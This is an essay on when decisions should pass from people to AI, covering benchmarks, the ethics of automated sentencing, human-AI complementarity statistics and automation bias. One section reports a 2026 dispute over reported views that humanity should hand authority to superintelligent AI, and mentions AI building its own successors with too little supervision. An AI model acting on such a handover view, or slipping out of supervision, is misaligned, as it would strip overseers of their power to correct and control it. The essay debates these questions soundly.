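Moor also suggested how to test competence. When the standards are clear, as in betting on horses, each decision turns out right or wrong, and a bettor who keeps picking winners does not need to explain how. When the standards are fuzzy, as in a professor's grading, people often cannot establish which decisions were right, so they also have to examine the justifications.

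Forecasting has clear standards, and machines now do very well at it. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). The best people are still about level with the best machines. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, whereas in spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

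The standards for judging research are less clear. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would score 60% or more about one time in 25, so even the best model may have had little skill. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

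These results support the competence argument for now, but not the claim that machines must always lack judgement. *TASTE* judged models against expert opinion, so a model with better judgement than the experts would also have lost marks. A likely reason the results of the two tests differ is that developers can train a model on a huge number of questions with known answers, but have far fewer reliable verdicts on research ideas. If so, machines may catch up once somebody finds a good way to score such ideas.

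Sentencing involves both kinds of standard. A court can count how many released prisoners reoffend, but it can't look up whether four years was a just sentence for a particular robbery. Moor would advise examining the system's reasons, but the imaginary system gives none. A court could establish that the system was more consistent than its judges and treated groups more evenly, but not that its sentences were just. We should therefore distrust any real system described this way, although that doesn't settle what to do with one whose merits were certain.

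### What it costs to keep a less accurate person

Suppose judges release 1,000 prisoners a year, of whom 200 commit a violent crime, and an automated system would release a different 1,000, of whom 150 would. Keeping the judges then means that 50 more released prisoners commit a violent crime each year. Their victims are harmed so that prisoners can have a hearing before a judge, and they have no say in it.

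Moor made the same case with medicine and cars. He saw a powerful moral argument for letting a computer make medical decisions if its diagnoses saved many lives, even if people wanted to make those decisions themselves. He thought there would be a persuasive argument for removing the human override from cars if computers drove more safely than people and accidents soared whenever people overrode them. He would even accept a less competent machine to spare people dangerous or very boring work. He ruled out computers only for decisions about our basic goals and values and the priorities among them.

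John Zerilli and co-authors (2019) proposed a more cautious rule that, with some exceptions, nobody should use a tool for high-stakes decisions unless it is much better than people at making them. They proposed it because people who supervise a tool that is usually right tend to stop checking it, and so give little protection against its remaining errors. The rule applies to each part of a decision separately, so a border agency could leave passport checks to a machine that met the standard while officers handled the rest. One exception is a tool that gives useful information but has obvious flaws, since people stay alert when they don't trust it.

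Suppose doctors miss 50 of every 1,000 tumours. If a tool misses 60 and the doctors come to rely on it, patients are worse off, and the rule that a tool must be much better than people is meant to prevent this. But if the tool misses 40, patients gain even if the doctors never look at another scan, and a hospital that waits for a better tool misses ten more tumours per 1,000 in the meantime. The best reason to require a wide margin is that the figure of 40 comes from a test. Real patients may differ from those in the test, and once the doctors have stopped checking, nobody is well placed to notice if the tool misses more.

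A safety margin of this kind doesn't justify keeping a decision with people permanently. Zerilli and co-authors thought that where a machine is clearly better, people should usually have no power to interfere with its output.

### Someone to answer for the choice

The remaining arguments would apply even to a perfectly accurate machine. The accountability argument is the one on IBM's slide with its missing step filled in. Somebody must be able to answer for a serious choice, and only people and the institutions they run can do that. Nobody can properly answer for a choice they did not make, so a person has to make the serious ones. Moor agreed that machines cannot answer for their choices, writing that "one cannot sue a computer".

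The argument's weak step is the claim that people can answer only for choices they made themselves. Ministers answer for thousands of decisions by officials they have never met. A justice minister could likewise answer for adopting the sentencing system, testing it and keeping it in use. Moor similarly held that people who delegate decisions to a computer have a continuing responsibility to ask how its competence has been demonstrated and why it would serve their values better than a person would.

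However, a minister can ask an official why a decision went wrong. As Berry recounts in *The Limits of Computation*, Weizenbaum complained in 1972 that nobody is responsible for "what the machine says" and nobody has a basis for challenging it. With the sentencing system, the minister could defend the average results but could not explain why one man got six years instead of four. Philosophers disagree about whether this leaves a responsibility gap. Adding a judge who merely copies and signs the number would not help, and Koutsikouri and colleagues rightly ask for more than "rubber stamping". The accountability argument therefore doesn't require a person to decide every case, but it does require somebody with the power to investigate the system and withdraw it.

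### Reasons for the person affected

A defendant may care more about getting a hearing than about who takes the blame for a mistake. According to the respect argument, anyone who takes away a person's liberty owes that person reasons and a chance to answer them. That chance matters only if whoever hears the answer can change the decision in response. The sentencing system provides no reasons and does not take the defendant's answer into account, so a court that uses it wrongs the defendant even when the sentence is right.

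This is a good argument against the imaginary system only because nobody can question that system. Most of the objection would not apply to a machine that explained its sentences and reconsidered them. Programs have offered reasons since the 1970s. Moor describes MYCIN, a program with over 200 rules that advised doctors on bacterial infections and could explain why it needed a piece of information and how it had reached a conclusion. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommended treatments acceptable. A current language model can also revise its answer after an objection. Human reasons have problems too. Koutsikouri and colleagues mention the "human black-box", the illusion that we understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones.

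A defender of the human judge can reply that a model may revise its answer without reconsidering it, because it may give way merely because the user insisted and not because the objection was good. A model has also never had any liberty to lose, and perhaps defendants are entitled to a hearing from someone who knows what prison would take from them. But some defendants might not want that hearing if it meant a longer sentence. A defendant might well choose three years in prison with no reasons given over five years with reasons.

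People also seem to want a hearing more for some decisions than for others. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) reports on workshops in which a German participant objected to hiring software that checks only whether applicants have studied or speak foreign languages, because "there are always some things in between". Yet participants sometimes accepted AI for complex technical tasks such as flying an aircraft, and one thought people might welcome it in hospitals if it helped to save lives. Workshop remarks cannot show how common these views are, but the pattern makes sense, because job applicants and defendants are being judged and have something to say about it, whereas a patient mainly wants the doctor to find the tumour.

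### Authority from the public

Courts and tax offices have power over people who cannot opt out. According to the legitimacy argument, such power is rightful only if the public grants it through procedures that also let the public take it back. Being good at the job is not enough. Moor notes that many people may be able to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power to do so, which comes from an election under the Constitution. Likewise, neither a brilliant law professor nor an accurate machine would have the right to sentence people without the public's authorization.

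But a parliament could give an automated sentencing system's decisions public authority by adopting the system by law, much as it enacts tax formulas that officials may not change. It could also repeal the law later.

This is a strong objection, though it assumes that parliament knows what it is adopting. Every sentence balances deterrence against mercy, and the system's balance is a value judgment, like the threshold for the welds, even if nobody has written it down. If nobody can question the system, parliament has voted for its results without seeing the values that produced them. Moor's rule that people should keep decisions about basic values is harder to follow than it sounds, because a society settles many of its priorities one case at a time. Repeal must also remain practical, and it may not be after 20 years in which no judge has passed a sentence.

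### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about whether handing authority to AI is legitimate. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. According to Mills, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and others reason that if AI proves better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often advocated human control of AI and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

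Executives at rival companies had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it is "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer if they must lose "all agency and control and voice in the future" in return. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, in The Straits Times, reported both remarks.

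Amodei answered Mills's report the same day in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* printed in full. He called it a terrible idea for AI to govern society, which he distinguished from AI completing a task. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised better or faster decisions, and that even if they were right, society should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He thought the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

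Amodei said he had mixed views on automating tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He expected automation to save many lives, but saw reasons to limit it where AI builds its own successors with too little supervision, where jobs disappear too quickly, or where people would rather do something themselves. He added that other companies sell similar products and accused some of their leaders of repeating slogans about human control. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) wrote that Axios stood by its report. Castro also suggested that the executives may differ less in practice than their rhetoric implies.

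Amodei, Altman and Wang have all publicly rejected government by AI, but they have said much less about which decisions count as governing. Mills quotes a February interview in which Amodei favoured handing "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. Amodei has also said that people should stay in charge of many things even if they decide worse. The two statements are consistent if the February remark was about things like driving, but his post did not discuss that remark.

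The distinction is clear enough for driving a car or setting a country's penalties for robbery, but sentencing one offender is both a task a machine could complete and a use of state power. Such tasks can also add up, so a government that automates every benefit claim, tax audit and criminal sentence has handed over much of its work, even if no one voted for government by AI. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's related fear that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

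The arguments favour dividing sentencing decisions among parliament, an automated system and a judge. Parliament could set and publish the balance between deterrence and mercy, the system could propose a sentence with reasons, and a judge with time to hear the defendant could change it. If the judges' changes led to more violent crime, parliament would have to decide how much more to accept for the sake of the hearing, because that is a value judgement that the system's accuracy cannot settle.

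## When a person and a machine together beat either alone

A judge who can change a sentence proposed by an automated system is there partly to catch the system's mistakes, but can also change a sentence that was right. The same is true of an engineer who can overrule the software's mark on a weld. Such reviewers reduce the number of errors only if they correct more than they introduce.

Complementarity is the case in which a person and a machine together do better than either does alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it for a set of cases whose right answers somebody has established. If E is the total error that each makes on those cases, a pair achieves complementarity when

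E(pair) < min(E(person), E(machine)).

Many studies use the easier test of whether the pair does better than the person alone. Suppose the engineer alone judges 85% of welds correctly, the software alone 90%, and the engineer with the software 88.5%. The software helps the engineer, but the company would misjudge fewer welds if it used the software by itself. If the company measured only the engineer's results before and after buying the software, it would count the arrangement as a success.

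Complementarity is also a limited standard. As Ferrario and colleagues note, a company can establish it only afterwards, so it doesn't help an engineer decide whether to rely on the software's assessment of a particular weld. It is relative to how well each performs alone, so an engineer who is right 55% of the time and software that is right 60% of the time would achieve it by reaching 62% together. It doesn't account for the time or resources the gain requires, even if the pair takes twice as long to avoid two errors. An overall gain can also hide a loss on one kind of case, such as thin-walled pipe.

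### The break-even rule

Suppose a machine gives an answer and a reviewer may override it. Let a be the probability that the machine is right. The reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share s of its right answers. The pair is then right with probability

a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × c.

This is larger than a only if the corrections, (1 − a) × c, outweigh the spoiled answers, a × s. Rearranging gives the break-even rule, under which the pair beats the machine only if

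c/s > a/(1 − a).

Suppose software checks 1,000 welds and gets 900 right. An engineer who reviews its answers, correcting 30 of the 100 errors but spoiling 45 of the right answers, lowers accuracy from 90% to 88.5%. The engineer corrects 30% of the errors and spoils only 5% of the right answers, a ratio of 6, but the ratio must be above 9 to improve on software that is 90% accurate. The table shows what happens when the same engineer reviews less or more accurate software.

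| Software's accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Pair's accuracy | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 82% | 4 |
| 90% | 30 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 88.5% | 9 |
| 99% | 3 of 10 | 49.5 of 990 | 94.35% | 99 |

The pair's accuracy rises with each improvement in the software, so a company that tracks only that figure would see steady progress even as the engineer goes from adding 20 right answers to removing 46.5. In practice c and s would probably change too, since an engineer who knows that the software is 99% accurate has reason to overrule it less often. But even an engineer who caught all ten of its errors would have to spoil fewer than ten of its 990 right answers to do better than the software alone.

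For yes-or-no questions, the rule is simply that more than half of the overrides must be right. In the example's 90% accuracy case, the engineer made 75 overrides, and only 30 (40%) were right. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general version. If the machine is more accurate than the person, and the pair never rejects an answer they agree on, then the pair beats either alone exactly when overrides in the person's favour are right more often than wrong.

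These figures count every error equally, but the pipeline company would not. Suppose it considers a missed crack as bad as nine needless repairs, and that all 30 corrections caught cracks the software had missed, while all 45 spoiled answers led to needless repairs. The engineer then prevented harm equal to 270 needless repairs and caused 45, so the pair beats the software despite making more mistakes. If instead the 30 corrections had prevented needless repairs and the 45 spoiled answers had been missed cracks, the engineer would have done far more damage than the drop from 90% to 88.5% suggests.

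### Two groups of doctors

Campagner and colleagues also collected results from seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw a machine's diagnosis and then gave a final one. Their counts can be used to calculate c and s for real reviewers. The table compares radiologists reading knee scans with endoscopists judging video clips of colorectal lesions.

| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
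|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors corrected | 203 of 306 (66%) | 1,199 of 2,865 (42%) |
| Machine's right answers spoiled | 249 of 1,242 (20%) | 424 of 7,715 (5.5%) |
| Ratio achieved | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Ratio needed | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Accuracy of clinicians alone | 76% | 77% |
| Accuracy of machine alone | 80% | 73% |
| Accuracy of the pair | 77% | 80% |

The radiologists caught a much larger share of their machine's errors than the endoscopists did, yet they made its results worse. The endoscopists caught fewer than half of the errors but rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one, and they were reviewing a weaker machine.

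Clinicians and the machine together did better than either alone in three of the seven studies. Working alone, the clinicians were more accurate than the machine in those three studies and less accurate in the other four. Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap" and suggest that a machine's high accuracy can discourage people from correcting it.

The counts from those four studies better fit a different explanation, that the clinicians lost accuracy mainly by trusting themselves too much. When they were wrong and the machine was right, they kept their answer in 1,339 of 2,016 cases (66%). When they were right and the machine was wrong, they gave up their answer in only 169 of 1,188 cases (14%). The procedure may have encouraged this, because people who have already committed to a diagnosis may be reluctant to drop it. All four studies also used a simulated machine. Reviewers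 who see the machine's answer first can make the opposite mistake and accept its errors, which is known as automation bias.

### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence from before generative AI became common. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, drawn from 74 papers selected out of 5,126. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports 370 effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

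| Pair compared with | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Better of the two, where the person was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Better of the two, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

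On average, people in the experiments did better with AI than without it, but the stronger of the two working alone did better than the pair. The loss from pairing them was largest where the AI was stronger, which is also where an employer has most reason to introduce AI.

In decision tasks, participants chose from a fixed set of options. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) lists classifying deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing medical cases as examples. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a summary or an image. The estimated gain for creation tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, although the difference between decision and creation tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in that people can leave to the AI, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person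 and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose between the two answers.

One set of experiments in their review shows why it matters whether the person or the AI is better at the task. The experiments used the same interface, the same pool of participants and AI of the same accuracy, 73%, for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, which was better than either alone. The break-even ratio was about 2.7 for both tasks because the AI was equally accurate, so the difference came from how well people chose when to overrule it. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine, which seems plausible and would mean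 that reviewing the machine's answers works worst for the people who most need its help.

Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or the AI's confidence in it, made no significant difference on average. Dividing the work between the person and the AI might have made a difference, but only three of the 106 experiments assigned them separate subtasks in advance. The average effect in those three was +0.22, with an interval wide enough to include a substantial loss.

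These averages combine very different experiments, and the results varied too much for a manager to use the averages to predict how a particular pair would do. The review also left out tasks that neither the person nor the machine can do alone, where any success by the pair would be a gain. Its studies end in June 2023, about seven months after the release of ChatGPT, so most of them tested older kinds of AI.

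The same researchers have since repeated their review for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and they continue to add new studies. By October 2026 the agents had covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. Pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35. Without eight outlying experiments, that shortfall shrank to 0.20. Pairs that divided the work did better than those that did not, though Vaccaro and colleagues treat such comparisons as exploratory.

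Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the update come with a measurement of the AI alone, so more than 90% cannot show whether a pair achieved complementarity. The pipeline also accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the models they test are well behind current ones. The break-even rule suggests that better models will make complementarity harder to reach in decision tasks, unless reviewers become more selective at the same rate.

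### Whether people had a chance to learn

People might choose better when to overrule a machine if they were told how their past choices turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) reports that only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 review included any condition with such feedback. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, without practice or feedback.

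Pairs scored +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, compared with the better of the person or the AI alone. The gap was wider in experiments where people also received explanations of the AI's answers, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. This is probably because an explanation can sound convincing whether or not the answer is right, and people learn which explanations to believe only by seeing the outcomes. This could also be why explanations made no difference on average in the original review.

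The evidence is still thin. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 effect sizes, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment in the set compared the same task with and without feedback, so the experiments that gave feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues say new experiments are needed to settle the question.

Even if feedback works, many reviewers get very little of it. The engineer on the pipeline learns that a weld was sound only if somebody cuts it open, and may hear about a missed crack years later or not at all. For jobs like this, the less encouraging results from experiments without feedback may be more realistic. The company could provide more feedback by cutting open a sample of the welds on which the engineer and the software disagreed and telling the engineer what it found.

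### Limits on combining two opinions

A company might instead let a formula make the final choice by combining the engineer's and the machine's opinions. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, studied what such a formula can guarantee. They assumed that both parties are calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the welds that a party gives a 70% chance of being cracked are cracked. The formula receives only the two parties' probabilities and classifies each weld as "cracked" or "sound", and both kinds of error count equally.

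Peng and colleagues required only that the formula never do worse than the *less* accurate party. They proved that a formula meets this standard only if it essentially always follows the same party. Any other formula, including averaging the probabilities or following whoever is more confident, will do worse than both parties in some situations.

Two honest and well-calibrated opinions can combine this badly. Suppose, for example, that the engineer and the software assess 900 welds as follows.

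| Engineer's estimate | Software's estimate | Welds | Actually cracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 50 | 35 |
| 2.5% | 10% | 400 | 10 |
| 10% | 70% | 50 | 35 |
| 10% | 2.5% | 400 | 10 |

Both are calibrated. For instance, the software's estimate is 10% for the 450 welds in the first two rows, and 45 of those are cracked. If each calls a weld cracked when its estimate is above 50%, each classifies 830 of the 900 correctly. But when one estimate is 70% and the other is 10%, the average is 40%, so a formula that averages them calls every weld sound and classifies only 810 correctly. Following the more confident party gives the same result, since 10% is further from 50% than 70% is. Calibration measures how reliable each party's estimates are overall, but not how reliable they are when the other party disagrees.

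The same table also shows a way around the theorem. If the company had kept a record of past disagreements, it would know that welds with one estimate of 70% and one of 10% are usually cracked. A formula that called those 100 welds cracked would be right about 850 of the 900, more than either party alone. Peng and colleagues accept that combining opinions can succeed if somebody has learned from data how the two parties' answers relate, or the parties make their judgements independently. Their theorem rules out only a guarantee of success. As Campagner and colleagues note, it also does not cover a reviewer who looks at the details of a case instead of applying a fixed formula to two numbers.

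The theorem has one exception. It is safe to follow a calibrated party that is completely certain, because calibration means that it is never wrong when certain. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party could make the decisions while the other only overrides obvious mistakes. Being 95% sure is not enough, because that estimate may be far off in the very cases where the two parties disagree.

A second limit is that the two parties may make the same errors. A reviewer who misses the same cracks as the software can correct few of its errors. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) model this in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* and derive a threshold for the correlation between the two parties' errors. Above it, no method of combining their answers and confidence levels can beat the better party, because most of the remaining disagreements are cases in which both are close to guessing. Their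 simple formula is exact only when both parties are little better than chance, so it would be unwise to use it to design a real inspection team. Shared errors still limit a team when the formula is inexact. Two radiologists who trained at the same hospital, for example, may share blind spots, and a second opinion from a colleague trained elsewhere would be more useful.

Guo and colleagues exclude discussions that lead to an answer neither party had at first. Their model does not cover, for example, an engineer who asks the software about a shadow on an image, orders a scan from another angle and finds a crack that both had missed. The break-even rule covers this case, as a corrected error, but cannot predict how often such cases will happen.

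### Ordering stock

Some pairs of people and machines do perform better together than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 participants play a classroom game in which they ordered stock for a product over many periods. Participants lost sales if they ran out and paid for storage if they ordered too much. Each played up to three rounds based on real sales data, with a different kind of help in each. Higher scores below mean more profit.

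| Who recommends and who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Conventional algorithm recommends, person decides | 0.466 |
| Language model decides after seeing the algorithm's advice | 0.482 |
| The same, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| Language model recommends and gives reasons, person decides | 0.534 |

For each round, Baek and colleagues took the higher of two scores, the person's without the language model and the language model's without a person. These higher scores averaged 0.484, and people who decided with the language model's advice beat that average by about 10%. The people "alone" still had the conventional algorithm's recommendation, so they probably scored higher than unaided people would have.

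An average like this could be misleading. If weak players copied the model and strong players ignored it, the group could beat both averages without anyone beating the better of their own play and the model's. Nobody played the same round twice, so Baek and colleagues could not measure each person's gain directly, but they could calculate the minimum share of people who gained. Suppose 80% of people would score 0.5 or less with the better of their own play and the model's, but only 20% do when they work with the model. Then at least 60% of people must do better with the model than either would alone. By this method, at least 30% to 60% of participants gained, depending on the round. However, the average gain per person was clearly positive in only one of the three rounds and was slightly negative in another.

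People improved on the model's recommendations mostly by noticing what had changed. In one round, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as on their way, and the model did not always detect this. Participants stopped counting on those orders and bought more. In another round, they ordered fewer blazers in the summer and more as autumn approached. They also reacted faster to jumps in demand. The model was capable of all this reasoning and did some of it, so Baek and colleagues conclude that people and the model had similar skills but made different mistakes. A stronger model might detect the lost orders every time, which would leave people less to add.

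Who had the final say also mattered. People who could only send the model occasional guidance did no better than people without the model, even though the model and the algorithm were the same as in the best arrangement. Ordering stock also differs from approving a weld. A reviewer can change a recommended order from 100 units to 120 rather than only accept or reject it, and a small mistaken adjustment costs little.

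### When the machine is far ahead

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and discuss the diagnosis. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system was right on 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On 325 more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80.3% of the time and the physicians 46.8%.

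The study compared AI with physicians but did not test the two together, so it cannot show whether a pair would have beaten the AI alone. The physicians also worked individually on cases that usually go to specialists or medical teams, who were not in the comparison, according to *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, a UA.News summary of a TechCrunch report. GPT-5 with a short prompt reached 78.9% without Microsoft's system of agents, so most of the lead came from the underlying model.

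The break-even rule shows roughly how hard it would be for one of these physicians to improve on the system. The system got about 253 of the 304 hard cases right and 51 wrong. Suppose a reviewing physician would alone have diagnosed 36% of each group correctly. This assumption favors the physician, because cases the system gets wrong are probably harder for physicians too. The physician would then have the right answer in about 18 of the system's 51 errors, and the wrong answer in about 162 of the cases it got right. To improve the results, the physician would have to insist on all 18 right answers and on no more than 17 of the 162 wrong ones, without knowing which were which.

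Few people could do that by comparing their own diagnosis with the machine's. But physicians can contribute without being better diagnosticians than the system. They can override it when they are certain, as Peng and colleagues suggest, for example if it diagnoses appendicitis in a patient who no longer has an appendix. They can also notice things that nobody entered into the system, such as a patient's hesitation when asked about alcohol. The study could not show this advantage because the physicians and the system worked from the same simulated cases. A physician who notices something new can enter it into the system and ask again, which is less risky than overruling its answer.

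Physicians can also help weigh the options, since an 88-year-old patient may not want a biopsy even if the system estimates the risk of cancer correctly. The arguments for keeping a person involved for the sake of accountability and respect also don't depend on the pair outperforming either alone, but keeping a person for those reasons does more harm if that person also overrules correct diagnoses.

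Microsoft plans to test the system with consenting patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, alongside their normal care, and to compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. To find out whether doctors improve on the system, the researchers would also have to show some doctors its recommendations and record what those doctors then decide.

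## Automation bias and how it arises

Automation bias means relying on automated output more than the evidence warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they act on a machine's wrong advice, for example when a doctor follows a diagnostic system's incorrect recommendation, or when someone repairs a sound weld because the software marked it, although the image shows no crack. They make an error of omission when they miss something because the machine did not flag it, such as a visible crack in an unmarked weld.

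The usual formal definition of automation bias comes from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, adopts their wording, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". That is, they take the machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for themselves. The EU's AI Act now mentions automation bias by name.

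### Students and pilots in a simulator

Mosier and Linda Skitka studied the bias in flight simulators in the 1990s, when computers in airliners were taking over navigation and detecting faults. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each completed eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid might miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

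Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student with the aid resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23% followed every one. The aid still raised the total score, because its users gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and lost about six on the 12 where it failed. At those rates, it would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five. People can therefore show a strong automation bias and still perform better with an aid than without one.

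Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots of airliners with computerised cockpits. The pilots made both kinds of error too.

### Complacency, reasonable trust and aversion

Complacency is checking a machine too little because it usually works. It concerns attention, while automation bias concerns the resulting decision. An engineer who should check the images the software left unmarked but no longer does is complacent, even in a week when the software misses nothing. An engineer who opens an image, sees a crack and still defers to the software has paid attention but relied too much on the software.

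Some trust is reasonable even though it occasionally fails. Suppose that 1 in 500 unmarked welds is cracked, that checking an image always reveals the crack, and that each check costs 0.02 times as much as a needless repair. If a missed crack is as bad as nine needless repairs, a check saves an average of 9/500, or 0.018, of a needless repair. That is slightly less than the check costs, so the engineer can reasonably leave the unmarked images unopened, although a cracked weld will sometimes get through. If a missed crack is as bad as 99 needless repairs, a check saves 0.198, almost ten times its cost, and an engineer who skips it is relying on the software too much.

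The wrong instructions in Skitka's study were a clear test of bias because the students could see the gauges and knew they were always right. The missed events are harder to judge because a student might sensibly have stopped watching the gauges to concentrate on the moving target. However, students with the aid followed the target no better than those without it.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, in which people reject a machine's advice when they would have accepted the same advice from a person. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2015 finding by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than people overall.

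Rejecting a machine's correct output can be as deadly as following an incorrect one. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification. Their decision was algorithm aversion only if they would have believed the same report from a person; otherwise, they were overconfident.

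### The comparison that reveals bias

A high rate of agreement with a machine does not prove bias. If software judges 980 of 1,000 welds correctly, an engineer who never makes a mistake will agree with it 98% of the time, and an engineer who signs without looking will agree 100%. Their decisions will differ only on the 20 welds that the software got wrong.

Even accepting a wrong answer from software does not prove automation bias. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in medicine, mentions a study of heart traces that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. This is worrying evidence from real patients, but some of those clinicians might have misread the trace without the software.

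To isolate the bias, researchers have to give comparable people the same cases with wrong advice and with no advice. The effect of the wrong advice is then

P(error | wrong advice) − P(error | no advice).

The same method works for errors of omission if the machine fails to flag a problem. A third group that receives correct advice shows how much the machine helps when it works.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment of this kind with 120 medical students, who prescribed drugs for nine imaginary patients. The prescribing software gave correct warnings, gave incorrect ones or had no warning system. In simple cases, students missed 38.3% fewer prescribing errors with correct warnings than with no warning system, but 33.3% more when the warning system was wrong. They also acted on false alarms in 65.8% of simple cases. Because the experiment included cases without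 a warning system, it shows that a faulty one was worse than none.

### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary resources and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

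| | Sound advice | Flawed advice | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The scores are averages across all six cases, but the flawed advice affected only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered the average score on the affected cases by about 28 points.

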